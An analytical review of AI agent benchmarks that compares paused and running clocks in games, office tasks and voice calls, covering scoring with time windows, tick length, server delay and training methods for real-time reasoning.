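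This lets the researchers closely control timing, such as how long the caller waits before answering or keeps talking after the agent cuts in. According to Ray and colleagues, Full-Duplex-Bench-V2, an earlier benchmark that streams speech in real time, can't set the moment of an interruption precisely. With a fixed seed, background noises and dropped pieces of audio also recur at the same points, but the words still change because both the agent and the caller run on models whose answers vary.

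The drawback is that neither the caller's thinking nor the agent's tool calls, such as looking up an order, take any conversational time. On a real phone line, the agent would have to fill or explain the silence during a slow lookup.

The provider's server may also keep computing while the simulated conversation is paused, which would give the agent thinking time that the audio clock doesn't record. Ray and colleagues tested artificial response delays of five seconds and reported "no adverse effects on agent behavior", but gave no figures. They also reported that 95% of the simulator's real delays are under about 1.5 seconds. The test makes it less likely that pauses harm the agent, but it doesn't show whether they help it. To show that, the researchers would need to publish the agents' scores and response times with and without the extra delay.

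### Schedules, notifications and default actions

A running clock is useful in a test only if something happens as time passes. In a game, the rules specify how things such as cars or a snake move. In an office task, somebody has to decide when each email arrives.

In ARE, designers write a graph of events that occur at fixed times or after other events have finished. Some events depend on a condition, such as a ride cancellation that occurs only if the agent has booked a ride. Others act as deadlines and can end the run, for example if the agent hasn't booked a ride within 30 seconds of the request. The graph lets the world respond to the agent and still unfold the same way whenever the agent takes the same actions at the same times.

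A notification policy determines which events the harness reports to the agent. Its three levels range from only the user's messages to every event. Gaia2 normally uses the middle level, which covers emails, messages and calendar events. An agent can also check an app without being notified. The notification level can make a failure hard to diagnose, because an agent that misses a price change may be too slow or may never have been told about it.

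Many timed tasks involve waits that would be tedious to run in full. When an ARE agent calls a "wait" tool, the simulation skips from one scheduled event to the next, so a task that spans hours can finish in minutes. Skipping ahead has little effect on the test because the model isn't computing during the wait.

The tests also differ in what happens when the agent doesn't act. In Tang and colleagues' tests, an answer that contains no valid action becomes "wait", but time still passes while the agent produces it. ARE needs no substitute action because other events go ahead without the agent. In τ-Voice, the caller responds to silence by asking whether anyone is there and, after two such attempts without an answer, becomes frustrated and ends the call. A silence of several seconds may therefore do little harm, while a longer one can cause the agent to fail the whole task.

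### Scoring with time windows

A score based only on the final state can miss bad timing. An agent that orders the cab after one minute leaves the same order in the app as one that waits three minutes. ARE's verifier therefore compares the agent's actions with a reference solution written by human annotators. It ignores actions that only read information and checks those that change something.

Froger and colleagues require the agent to use the right tools with the right contents, take dependent actions in the right order, act within a time window, and complete every action in the solution. The verifier checks items such as an email's identifier for an exact match and uses a language model to judge free text. The time window is centred on the correct delay after an earlier action. In the cab example, the three minutes run from the agent's message, so an agent that sends the message late doesn't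 automatically fail on the cab as well.

Meta's researchers tested the verifier on 450 recorded runs they had labelled by hand and compared it with a simpler judge, a language model given all the actions and criteria at once.

| | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of accepted runs that were actual successes, and recall is the share of actual successes that the judge accepted. Together, these figures imply that about a third of the runs were successes, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with roughly two-thirds of the labels. Compared with that baseline, agreement of 0.98 is very good and 0.72 is poor.

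But the labels recorded the outcome that the verifier was supposed to give. High agreement therefore shows that the verifier applies its rules correctly, but the rules themselves could still be wrong. For instance, an agent fails if it sends a message through one app when the reference solution uses another, even if the user wouldn't care. The agreement figure also covers whole runs, so it doesn't show how accurate the timing check is on its own. The time window the designers chose determines whether a cab ordered after three and a half minutes counts as late.

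Some time windows may also test the harness more than the model. Gaia2's standard harness allows one tool call per step, and *ARE* acknowledges that this can make tasks that require several simultaneous actions impossible. Froger and colleagues later tried a harness that makes calls in parallel. It saved time and tokens but didn't improve performance. This suggests that the one-call limit wasn't the main cause of failure overall, though it could still cause failures on individual timed tasks.

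Other benchmarks score timing less directly. Pan and colleagues score an agent by the furthest progress it reaches, so a crash stops it from earning more points but takes none away. Ray and colleagues set short windows for particular behaviours. An agent has two seconds to stop talking after the caller interrupts, and it makes an error if it falls silent within one second of the caller murmuring "mm-hmm".

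### Tick length sets the shortest visible error

If an environment changes only once every $D$ seconds, the moment at which an action takes effect gets rounded up to the next tick. For an agent that observes the world exactly on a tick and responds after $L$ seconds, the action age is

$$A = D\left\lceil \frac{L}{D} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. All response latencies that round up to the same tick have the same effect, so the test can't tell them apart.

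| Test | Finest step | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, wall-clock runs | 6 minutes per move | Whether an answer took ten seconds or five minutes |
| Tang and colleagues | 1 second between screenshots | A reaction to something that appears and vanishes between screenshots |
| Pan and colleagues, Snake | 667 ms per move | Whether an answer took 100 or 600 milliseconds |
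| Ray and colleagues | 200 ms of audio | Differences in timing within a single tick |

A test can use different time steps for seeing and acting. Tang and colleagues apply each action as soon as it is ready, but then give the agent the most recent scheduled screenshot. An agent that finishes after 1.9 seconds, for example, receives a screenshot that is already 0.9 seconds old. This delay comes from the test's sampling rate and most affects the fastest agents, which might otherwise have acted on newer information. In τ-Voice, the audio advances in steps of 200 milliseconds, but the simulated caller considers whether to interrupt only every two seconds. The benchmark can therefore measure an agent's reaction to an interruption quite finely, but the timing of the interruptions themselves is coarser than the 200-millisecond step suggests.

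Shorter ticks reveal smaller errors, but when a test runs on a wall clock, they also make it more sensitive to incidental factors such as network delay. A delay of 50 milliseconds takes up a quarter of a 200-millisecond tick but a negligible part of a six-minute step. In the Snake game described earlier, the snake would have survived if the connection had been 160 milliseconds faster, even with the same model and decision.

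### What still varies between runs

The clock determines which of these accidents can reach the score:

| Source of variation | Wall clock | ARE's generation time | Token clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server load | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network delay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware that runs the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rate limits and failed requests | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Model happens to think longer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

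Server load alone can determine the result, as Barazandeh and colleagues' test on a single processor showed. A laboratory that runs its own model can control the load and avoid rate limits, as *ARE* recommends, but its results then reflect performance on its own hardware. Customers who use the same model through a busy provider may get quite different results.

The variation in the last row remains whichever clock a test uses. A model can answer the same prompt briefly in one run and at length in the next, and where thinking takes up test time, the longer answer also arrives later. Repeated runs therefore matter more here than in a turn-based test. Wen and colleagues ran each setting 32 times, with four samples of the model's answers for each of eight versions of the game. Tang and colleagues ran each task three times and also report how often an agent succeeded in all three attempts. On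 the wall clock, the highest score on that measure was 36%, while the highest average success rate was 44%. The gap shows that success is unreliable, but it doesn't separate the model's effect from the server's.

### Tests called "asynchronous"

A test labeled "asynchronous" may still pause the world during inference. Researchers can check by asking whether the outcome could change if the agent took the same actions but needed longer to choose each one. If it couldn't, the test is turn-based with respect to response latency.

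*Robotouille* (2025), a cooking benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, uses "asynchronous" for tasks that contain delays, such as boiling water. A good agent puts the pot on and chops vegetables in the meantime. This tests planning, and it works even if the pot boils for three game steps and the game stops between them. Separately, the benchmark offers a choice between turn-based and real-time play for tasks with two to four agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues also found that agents fail in closely related ways on synchronous and asynchronous tasks, mostly because they don't recover from breaking a rule or making a small mistake. A turn-based test can catch these planning errors.

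Simulating a long period isn't enough either. In Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a vending-machine business, time advances only when the agent acts, and the harness delivers new events together each simulated morning. An agent could therefore spend an hour on every decision without losing a customer. ARE passes the check in its normal mode but not in instant mode. Although normal mode stops the clock during inference, a slower answer makes the world advance further before the action takes effect.

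## How do results change when the same tasks run on a paused and a running clock?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that run the same tasks on a paused and a running clock and change nothing else. Agents usually do far worse on the running clock, and in two of these experiments the switch reversed which agent did better. Some results are weaker evidence than they appear, though, because the running version was so fast or so hard that an agent scored almost nothing.

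### Two models in six games

Pan and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol and the faster Jev on ten test tasks in each of six games. Scores measure progress towards a fixed target, and reaching it earns 100 points. The targets include 85 pieces of food in Snake, 260 cleared lines in Tetris, and 25 pipes in Bird, where the player flaps through gaps between pipes. In River, the player steers and shoots.

| Game | Sol, paused | Sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running | Jev, 1.5× speed | Jev, 2× speed |
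|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 | 19.12 | 17.40 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 | 2.47 | 1.65 |
| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 | 19.92 | 4.87 |
| Temple | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 | 5.94 | 5.07 |
| River | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 | 10.15 | 6.17 |
| Bird | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 | 7.73 | 4.53 |
| Average | 43.85 | 1.51 | 28.31 | 13.51 | 10.89 | 6.62 |

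Sol leads on the paused clock and Jev on the running clock in every game except River, where Jev leads on both. Sol's paused lead in Snake is only three points, which is too small to trust with ten tasks, but in the other four games it is between 18 and 30 points. This is good evidence that a turn-based test can rank the wrong agent first. The averages don't show which errors are impossible in a paused game. Identifying those errors takes time-stamped records, like the one of the fatal left turn in Snake.

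Sol's scores on the running clock are close to those of an agent that doesn't play. Its 0.12 in Snake amounts to one piece of food in ten games, and four other models in the benchmark have the same score. In Temple, Sol scored 0.63 at normal speed, 1.5 times normal speed and twice normal speed. These repeated values are probably the scores an agent gets when its actions come too late to matter. In Tetris, Sol's median response takes 31 seconds, long enough for a piece to fall at least 69 rows.

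The comparison shows that Sol can't play these games live, but the 42-point drop in its average doesn't measure how much a particular delay lowers its score. A model that answered in ten seconds instead of 19 might score just as low. The comparison also doesn't test slower tasks, where Sol might keep its lead.

The design has two other weaknesses. The timing information shown to the agent changes with the pace of the game, and the harness describes each game in text and offers a list of legal choices. The list suits Jev, which works by choosing from such lists, and the text description leaves out the time and mistakes involved in reading a screen. Neither weakness looks large enough to explain a reversal across five games.

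### The Bird exception and the faster clocks

Jev scored slightly higher in Bird with the game running than with it paused, the only such case among the twelve pairs of scores. Its running score of 7.07 points, an average over three runs of ten games, corresponds to 53 pipes in 30 games. If the paused score also covers three runs, it corresponds to 52 pipes.

Pan and colleagues suggest that delay does little harm in Bird because of the game's controls. The agent chooses one of eight complete schedules of flaps, and the bird keeps following the old schedule until a new choice arrives. They present this as an interpretation, since no experiment isolates the effect of the controls. Another possibility is that Jev plays Bird too badly for delay to lower its score much, because even with the game paused it cleared fewer than two pipes per game.

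Speeding up the clock usually lowered Jev's scores. At 1.5 times normal speed, however, it gained about two points in Tetris and one and a half in River, then its scores in both games fell at twice normal speed. There is no obvious reason a moderately faster clock would help, and chance could easily produce gains this small. Scores also depend heavily on which tasks the researchers use. With the same instructions, Jev averaged 8.63 on the ten River test tasks and 20.35 on ten validation tasks.

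The fall in Snake is much larger, from 14.98 to 2.47, and Jev's latencies suggest a cause. A move in Snake lasts 667 milliseconds at normal speed and 444 milliseconds at 1.5 times that speed. One Jev response in twenty takes 440 milliseconds or more, so nearly all responses beat the clock at normal speed, but about 5% miss it at the faster setting. If misses are independent, the chance of making 14 decisions in a row without one is

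$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$$

A long game contains many decisions, and one late move can end it. At twice normal speed a move lasts 333 milliseconds, about the same as Jev's median latency, so roughly half of its responses would be late. This assumes that each observation falls on a tick and that latency doesn't change with the speed of the game. When an agent is already close to the time limit, a modest increase in speed can cause a sudden drop in performance.

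### Fast models that score as badly as slow ones

Pan and colleagues also ran eleven other models with the clock running. Nine are decision models like Jev, and two are language models.

| Model | Type | Average score | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B | Decision | 16.62 | 0.82 s |
| Clef 27B | Decision | 16.34 | 0.65 s |
| Jev | Decision | 13.51 | 0.52 s |
| StartLux 4B | Decision | 12.22 | 0.28 s |
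| Clef-flash 9B | Decision | 7.66 | 0.31 s |
| JevK5 4B | Decision | 7.42 | 0.25 s |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language | 5.95 | 1.60 s |
| GLiClass 0.4B | Decision | 4.42 | 0.40 s |
| mini-Jev | Decision | 4.01 | 0.47 s |
| decision-model-preview | Decision | 3.80 | 0.87 s |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Language | 2.44 | 7.72 s |
| Open-Jev-2B | Decision | 1.65 | 0.41 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language | 1.51 | 18.97 s |

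Speed alone doesn't determine a model's score on a running clock. All ten decision models answer in less than a second on average, but their scores differ by a factor of ten. Open-Jev-2B is more than 40 times faster than Sol but scores almost the same. In Bird, Clef 27B scored 36.80 with the game running, higher than Sol's 33.20 with the game paused.

The averages hide large differences between games. StartLux 27B earned more than two-thirds of its points in Tetris and Temple, and it might not have come first with a different set of games. Pan and colleagues compared the paused and running clocks only for Jev and Sol, so the table doesn't show how the other models would have ranked in a turn-based test.

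### Slowing the world down in steps

Comparing only paused and running clocks doesn't show whether pausing changes the task in some other way. Testing intermediate speeds helps answer that question. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small games and ran them live, slowed down and paused. In one game, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving in three dimensions. The agent sees only screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard.

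They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. At the higher level, called xHigh, Astra completed 9% of the games at their natural speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth and 75% when the games were paused. If late responses caused most of the failures, one would expect a steady rise like this.

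The games can be solved at normal speed. Each comes with a program that solves it by reading the game's internal state, and one of the researchers, seeing the games for the first time, solved 9 of 20 chosen at random. That 45% is a rough benchmark because it comes from one person and 20 games, but it is far above Astra's 9%.

Even at a sixty-fourth of normal speed, where the game advances only 0.16 seconds during a ten-second response, Astra remained 18 points below its paused score. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some games stay difficult as long as anything moves. Their paused condition also removes the need to predict where an object will be next, because the game runs through an observation window and then freezes on the last frame until the action is carried out.

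A separate comparison also suggests that some of the gain from pausing comes from making the scene easier to understand. For every game, the researchers made a counterpart that poses the same problem but doesn't require the player to act in real time. If pausing only prevented late actions, it shouldn't help much in these counterparts. But for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, pausing raised the pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4% in the counterparts that require reasoning about change over time. In the others, the rise from 45.2% to 52.7% wasn't statistically significant.

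The counterparts also show which models the running clock can say something about.

| Model | Real-time games | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, xHigh | 9% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, xHigh | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna, xHigh | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

The two Qwen models fail on both versions, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of delay. For Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a turn-based test would miss most of the failures. It would still lead to the right choice of model, because the order is the same in both columns apart from a tie. Pan and colleagues found that the order reversed, while Aggarwal and Welleck did not, probably because Pan and colleagues included a model designed to answer quickly. When every model is slow, the most capable one can stay ahead with the clock running, although a lead of four games in 100 is weak evidence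 for this.

The pass rates don't show how many of the failures could happen only on a running clock. While the keyboard is frozen, an agent can't click where a key used to be, but it can still misread the keyboard or forget part of the code.

The size of the gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the games. They told the AI agents that wrote the games to make delay matter, and other agents looked for shortcuts, such as a brake that stops the moving parts. The results therefore show how much delay can hurt performance, not how often it does in ordinary computer work. The agents that wrote the games ran on GPT-6 Astra, which might favour Astra over other models, but this can't explain why Astra does so much worse on a running clock than on a paused one.

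The results also depend on the harness. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its pass rate on the live games rose from 9% to 31%, while its score on the paused counterparts rose by only eight points. In the live keyboard game, Astra wrote a script that found the moving keys in the screenshots and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. The model's responses were still slow, but the script could act between them.

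### Timed tasks on a simulated phone

Gaia2 tests the effect of delay in office and household tasks, where seconds matter less often than in games. Its Time category contains 160 tasks, including the cab order described earlier. When a task specifies a delay, an action counts as on time if it happens at most 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after the correct moment. Froger and colleagues ran each task three times counting the time the model took to generate its output, and again in instant mode, which comes close to pausing the clock.

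The models that reason most gained the most from instant mode, in which thinking takes no time. GPT-5 at high effort failed every task in all three timed runs but completed 34.4% of them in instant mode. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

Sonnet is ahead when generation takes time and GPT-5 is ahead in instant mode, though this reversal is likely but not certain. Sonnet's lead with the clock running is secure, because GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 480 runs. GPT-5's lead of 7.7 points in instant mode is less certain. It is about 2.6 standard errors if all 480 runs per model are independent, but the three runs of each task resemble each other. Counting only the 160 tasks reduces the lead to about 1.5 standard errors.

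The scores also show how performance changes as a model thinks more. The Execution category tests long sequences of changes, such as updating the ages of many contacts, and has no comparable time windows.

| Model | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |
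| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1% | 8.5% |

For GPT-5, each increase in effort raised the Execution score and lowered the Time score. Someone who chose an effort setting by its Execution score would pick the one that never meets a deadline. But Sonnet did slightly better in both categories with thinking than without it. Froger and colleagues found that the thinking version writes more at each step but takes fewer steps, which may explain why it lost no time overall.

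The result is complicated by the standard harness, which makes only one tool call at a time and so rules out success on some timed tasks. Allowing parallel calls cut GPT-5's average time in this category by 207 seconds at low effort, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. The parallel test did not include GPT-5 at high effort, which had the most to gain.

Second, the measured delay includes time on the provider's server, so heavy load at OpenAI could lower GPT-5's score. The 0.0% score describes GPT-5 as customers could use it in 2025, and some of the runs might have succeeded on a faster server. Instant mode removes both thinking time and server time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

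### More thinking helps mainly when the clock is paused

The models in Gaia2 are from 2025, but experiments with 2026 models show a similar pattern. Aggarwal and Welleck varied reasoning effort on more than one clock, as did Tang and colleagues, who ran their 50 web and game tasks on a wall clock, a paused clock, and their token clock.

| Model | Effort | Clock paused | Clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
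| GPT-6 Astra (Aggarwal and Welleck) | Low to xHigh | 58% to 75% | 8% to 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Tang and colleagues) | Low to high | 42% to 58% | 16% to 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Tang and colleagues) | Low to high | 62% to 70% | 44% to 30%, token clock |

On the paused clock, more effort helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared, but the effect varied by model when the clock was running. Kimi-K3 improved from 24% to 36% on the token clock, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live improved from 6% to 8% on the wall clock.

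With only 50 tasks, none of these individual changes on a running clock is convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 16% to 8%, for example, is a difference of four tasks. There is good evidence that extra thinking no longer reliably helps when the clock is running, but weaker evidence that it does harm. The clearest case of harm is still GPT-5 in Gaia2.

For Astra, extra effort brought one more success in 100 live games. It also raised the average cost of an attempt from $2.76 to $4.50 and the average length from 4.3 to 7.2 minutes. With the clock paused, the same change brought 17 more successes, so a tester who had seen only those results would have had good reason to pay for the extra effort.

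### How much of the drop comes from slow servers

A provider with faster hardware could shrink the gap between paused and running scores without changing the model. Tang and colleagues' token clock removes differences between servers, so comparing it with the other two clocks gives a rough idea of how much those differences matter.

| Model, high effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
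|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 56 points lower on the wall clock than on the paused clock, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 46 points lower. On the token clock, where every model generates tokens at the same speed, the drops would have been 40 and 36 points, so most of the loss remains. The difference between the two models' drops shrinks from 10 points to 4, which suggests that faster service accounts for part of Gemini's advantage on the wall clock.

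Other models change rank more. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live are streaming models, built to respond while input is still arriving. Among the six models at high effort, they came third and joint fourth on the wall clock but fifth and sixth on the token clock. Fast service may therefore explain part of their higher rank on the wall clock.

How much of the drop is attributed to the model rather than the server also depends on the token clock's rate. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of tasks at 32 tokens per simulated second, 44% at 64, and 62% when generation took no simulated time. With a higher standard rate, the model would score better and more of the drop would be attributed to the server. No rate is neutral, because a model's generation speed depends on its size and the hardware.

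### Games that defeated models on both clocks

An earlier comparison shows that pausing the clock reveals little when the task is too hard. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had seven models play ten video games from the 1990s in real time, and included a version called Lite that pauses while the model thinks. The best models at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the real-time benchmark and 1.6% of Lite.

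The threefold rise in these two models' average scores comes entirely from averaging over fewer games, since pausing changed neither model's score on the games that the two versions share. Both models scored 4.8% in Kirby's Dream Land and zero in every other game. Dividing 4.8 by the ten live games gives 0.48, and dividing it by the three test games in Lite gives 1.6.

Of the 21 scores for seven models on the three shared games, only one differed between the paused and live versions. GPT-4o reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land when the game was paused but not when it ran live. Zhang and colleagues report that every model made more progress in the paused games when they measured progress by hand on a finer scale. That would support the weakest sense of a missed failure, in which the same agent scores worse in real time, but the standard scores are too close to zero to confirm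 it or to rank the models.

Another limit of the comparison is that each model played each game once, although repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on three games varied little. In games made for the MS-DOS operating system, such as the shooter Doom II, Lite also supplies five recent frames, so the agent gets different information as well as more time.

The models' mistakes would have made them fail whether the clock was paused or running. In Link's Awakening, an adventure game, they saw that the exit was at the bottom of the room and kept pressing "down" no matter where the character stood. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash fired all its ammunition at an enemy that was already dead.

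## Do running-clock tests measure anything beyond speed?

One objection to all of these results is that they measure only speed. An agent's delay depends on its chips, server load and network connection, none of which is part of the model's ability to decide. GPT-6.1 Sol lost to Jev in the running games because it took 19 seconds per response, and it would probably win if faster chips produced the same answers in half a second. On this view, a running-clock score just combines a paused score with a latency figure, and testers should report the two separately because the combined score goes out of date whenever a provider installs new hardware.

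Some evidence suggests that scores fall on a running clock because agents respond slowly. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models and a simple rule-based bot in a three-dimensional shooting game that either paused while the agent responded or advanced every 250 or 40 milliseconds. In the single-player version, the bot, which answers almost instantly, scored 0.37 out of 1 in all three settings, so the running clock did not hurt an agent with almost no delay. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a median latency of 3.2 seconds, fell from 0.93 when the game paused to 0.22 at 250 milliseconds and 0.16 at 40 milliseconds. Qwen-3.5 27B, which answers in about 0.2 seconds, fell only from 0.36 to 0.31 at 250 milliseconds and overtook Gemini.

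Wen and colleagues' results for a planning agent, which reasons at length before it moves, support the same conclusion. Its average score over three games was 0.92 when the game advanced once every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it advanced once every 4,000. Chips eight times faster would therefore raise the lower score to about 0.92, provided that the agent's reasoning stayed the same length.

Fast models can also do badly on a running clock, as the decision models in Pan and colleagues' games did, but this doesn't show that the tests measure anything beyond speed, because those models may do badly on a paused clock too. In *ROAR*, the two fastest models typically answer in less than a tenth of a second and scored 0.01 or less in the single-player game at either running speed, but they scored only 0.06 and 0.12 on the paused clock. Showing that the tests measure something more would require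 a difference in running scores that the paused score and latency together would not predict.

### Two agents with the same figures

Such a difference is possible. Suppose an agent has 1.5 seconds to make half of its decisions and 15 seconds to make the other half. It answers correctly 60% of the time after one second of thought and 90% of the time after nine seconds. A late answer gets no credit.

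| Agent | Urgent decisions | Other decisions | Average latency | Paused score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 9 s | 5 s | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 9 s | 1 s | 5 s | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The agents have the same paused score and the same distribution of latencies, but A scores more than twice as much on the running clock because it thinks quickly when it has to. An error of this kind occurred in Barazandeh and colleagues' simulated laboratory, where the gain predicted from average quality and the share of answers on time was about three times the agent's actual gain.

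If chips became ten times faster, though, B would answer its urgent questions in 0.9 seconds and the two agents would score the same. So two summary figures can mislead a tester today, even if enough speed would eventually remove the problem.

The illustration also shows why latency doesn't belong to hardware alone. For a model that generates $n$ tokens at a speed of $v$ tokens per second, with other delays $c$, response latency is

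$$L = \frac{n}{v} + c$$

Hardware and servers largely determine $v$ and $c$, but $n$ depends on how long the agent chooses to think.

### Training one model for a moving world

Schneider and colleagues held $v$ fixed and varied the agents' training. Every agent started from Qwen3-4B, and the token clock kept faster hardware from giving any of them an advantage. Their method, real-time reasoning training, makes three changes to ordinary turn-based training.

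The first change was to train the agent in games that keep moving while it reasons, so that it learns the consequences of acting late. The second was to insert each new observation into the agent's reasoning as soon as the game produces it. In the usual design, the agent keeps reasoning about the old board until it acts, even if it has missed three updates.

The third was a gradually faster clock. Training starts with 1,600 tokens between updates and shortens the interval every 40 training steps until it reaches the target at step 640. For a target of 50 tokens, this means multiplying the interval by

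$$\rho = \left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{40/640} \approx 0.81$$

at each change, a cut of about a fifth. The agent can first learn to play well and then learn to do so with less thought.

The researchers measured the reward each version earned in Snake, where 1 means completing every objective. The last column is for a Snake task they left out of training.

| Training | 200 tokens per update | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
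|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based only | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + games that keep moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + gradually faster clock | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

At 50 tokens, reward rose by 0.83, of which moving games contributed 0.53, the gradually faster clock 0.25, and observations during reasoning only 0.05. At 200 tokens, observations during reasoning added 0.38 and the faster clock added nothing. Perhaps new information helps only an agent with enough time left to think about it. The shares also depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes, so a different order could have given observations a larger share at 50 tokens.

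An objector could say that the agent has merely learned to be brief. A comparison in Frogger makes that explanation inadequate. The forced agent described earlier was never late, while the agent with all three changes was free to miss an update, and sometimes did. These are their results on the same new Frogger task:

| Update interval | Forced agent: won | Real-time training: failed by inaction | Real-time training: failed by action | Real-time training: won |
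|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 97.2% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| 200 tokens | 27.8% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 91.8% |
| 100 tokens | 27.3% | 11.6% | 0.1% | 88.3% |
| 50 tokens | 24.2% | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

At 50 tokens, the agent with real-time training lost 19% of its games by failing to act in time, yet it won nearly three times as often as the agent that was never late. An agent that answered at once, without reasoning, earned less on average than either. The benefit of real-time training therefore comes from thinking longer in some positions than in others. Real-time training at 50 tokens also helped this model more than an eightfold increase in speed would have, since the agent with turn-based training won 49.2% of games at 400 tokens.

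The experiment doesn't rule out the objection, because Schneider and colleagues don't report each agent's score on a paused clock or how many tokens it uses per decision. If the forced agent kept its token limit, it would probably score worse on a paused clock too, and those two figures might then have predicted the agents' order on the running clock. The decisive test would compare two agents on a running clock after matching them on both figures.

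The study also covers only one model, with 4 billion parameters, in two simple grid games. Gradually speeding up the clock requires control over the pace of the environment, which a trainer wouldn't have in the physical world. On the new Snake task, this method added only 0.03 at 50 tokens, so part of what the agent learned from it may apply only to the tasks it practised.

### Thinking and acting at the same time

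A different harness can also change the result without any training. Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker runs two language models at once. The planning thread uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to work through a long plan based on the state at the time it started. The reactive thread uses DeepSeek V3, which answers without extended reasoning. This second thread starts shortly before each update, reads the latest state and whatever the planning thread has written so far, and chooses a move before time runs out.

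In one game of Snake, V3 running alone went for the nearest food and collided three moves later. R1 running alone worked out that this food led into a trap, but it was still reasoning about a board two moves old. AgileThinker's reactive thread could use the unfinished analysis, and it steered towards safer food.

These are average scores over the three games, at medium difficulty:

| Tokens per update | R1 alone, planning | V3 alone, reacting | AgileThinker |
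|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

With the slowest clock, which is close to a paused one, R1 alone scores slightly higher than AgileThinker. Someone choosing a design from that row would see no reason to add a second thread, yet at 4,000 tokens AgileThinker scores more than ten times as much as R1 alone. Both designs generate tokens at the same rate, but AgileThinker uses more computing power because it generates two streams of text for part of each step.

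A simpler remedy would be to cut off R1's reasoning when time runs out. Wen and colleagues tried this with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and R1 averaged 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. In their records, R1 made meaningful moves mainly when its reasoning fit within the limit. When the harness cut it off, R1 usually made no move, presumably because an unfinished analysis often contains no decision. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, R1 scored 0.66 in Overcooked but still zero in Freeway. AgileThinker avoids the problem because a second model turns the unfinished reasoning into a move.

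A second thread seems to add little when time is very short. In Snake at 4,000 tokens, V3 alone scored 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, DeepSeek V3.2, on the hardest level of each game. At 8,000 tokens AgileThinker averaged 0.55, against 0.42 for the reactive design alone, but at 4,000 tokens it averaged 0.39, slightly below the reactive design.

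### Better instructions for the same fast model

Pan and colleagues kept the model and the clock the same and changed only the model's written instructions. In their method, TORSI, GPT-6.1 Sol writes instructions for Jev, a faster model. Jev first plays ten practice tasks per game on the running clock. Sol studies the failures, returns to saved positions, and tries other moves with the game paused or slowed. It then drafts new instructions, and Jev tries them at its normal speed. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise the score on ten separate tasks. Jev plays the scored games without help from Sol.

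After two rounds, Jev's average on the test tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, and its score rose in all six games. The lessons are specific. In Mario, Jev should release the jump button before starting another jump. In Snake, it should check the turn after the next one and avoid chasing food into a dead end.

The improvement shows that a model's speed alone doesn't determine its running-clock score. It is weaker evidence that a running clock measures something a paused test misses, because advice about dead ends would help in a paused game too. Pan and colleagues don't report Jev's paused-clock score with the new instructions. If that score rose by as much, TORSI would mostly have made Jev better at the game.

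A further comparison suggests that some of the lessons do concern timing. After one round, Jev scored 14.14 points with instructions based on Sol's practice alone, and 19.35 when Jev had also tried the drafts on the running clock before Sol finished them. But almost half of the difference came from one game, Temple, and the researchers didn't equalise total practice.

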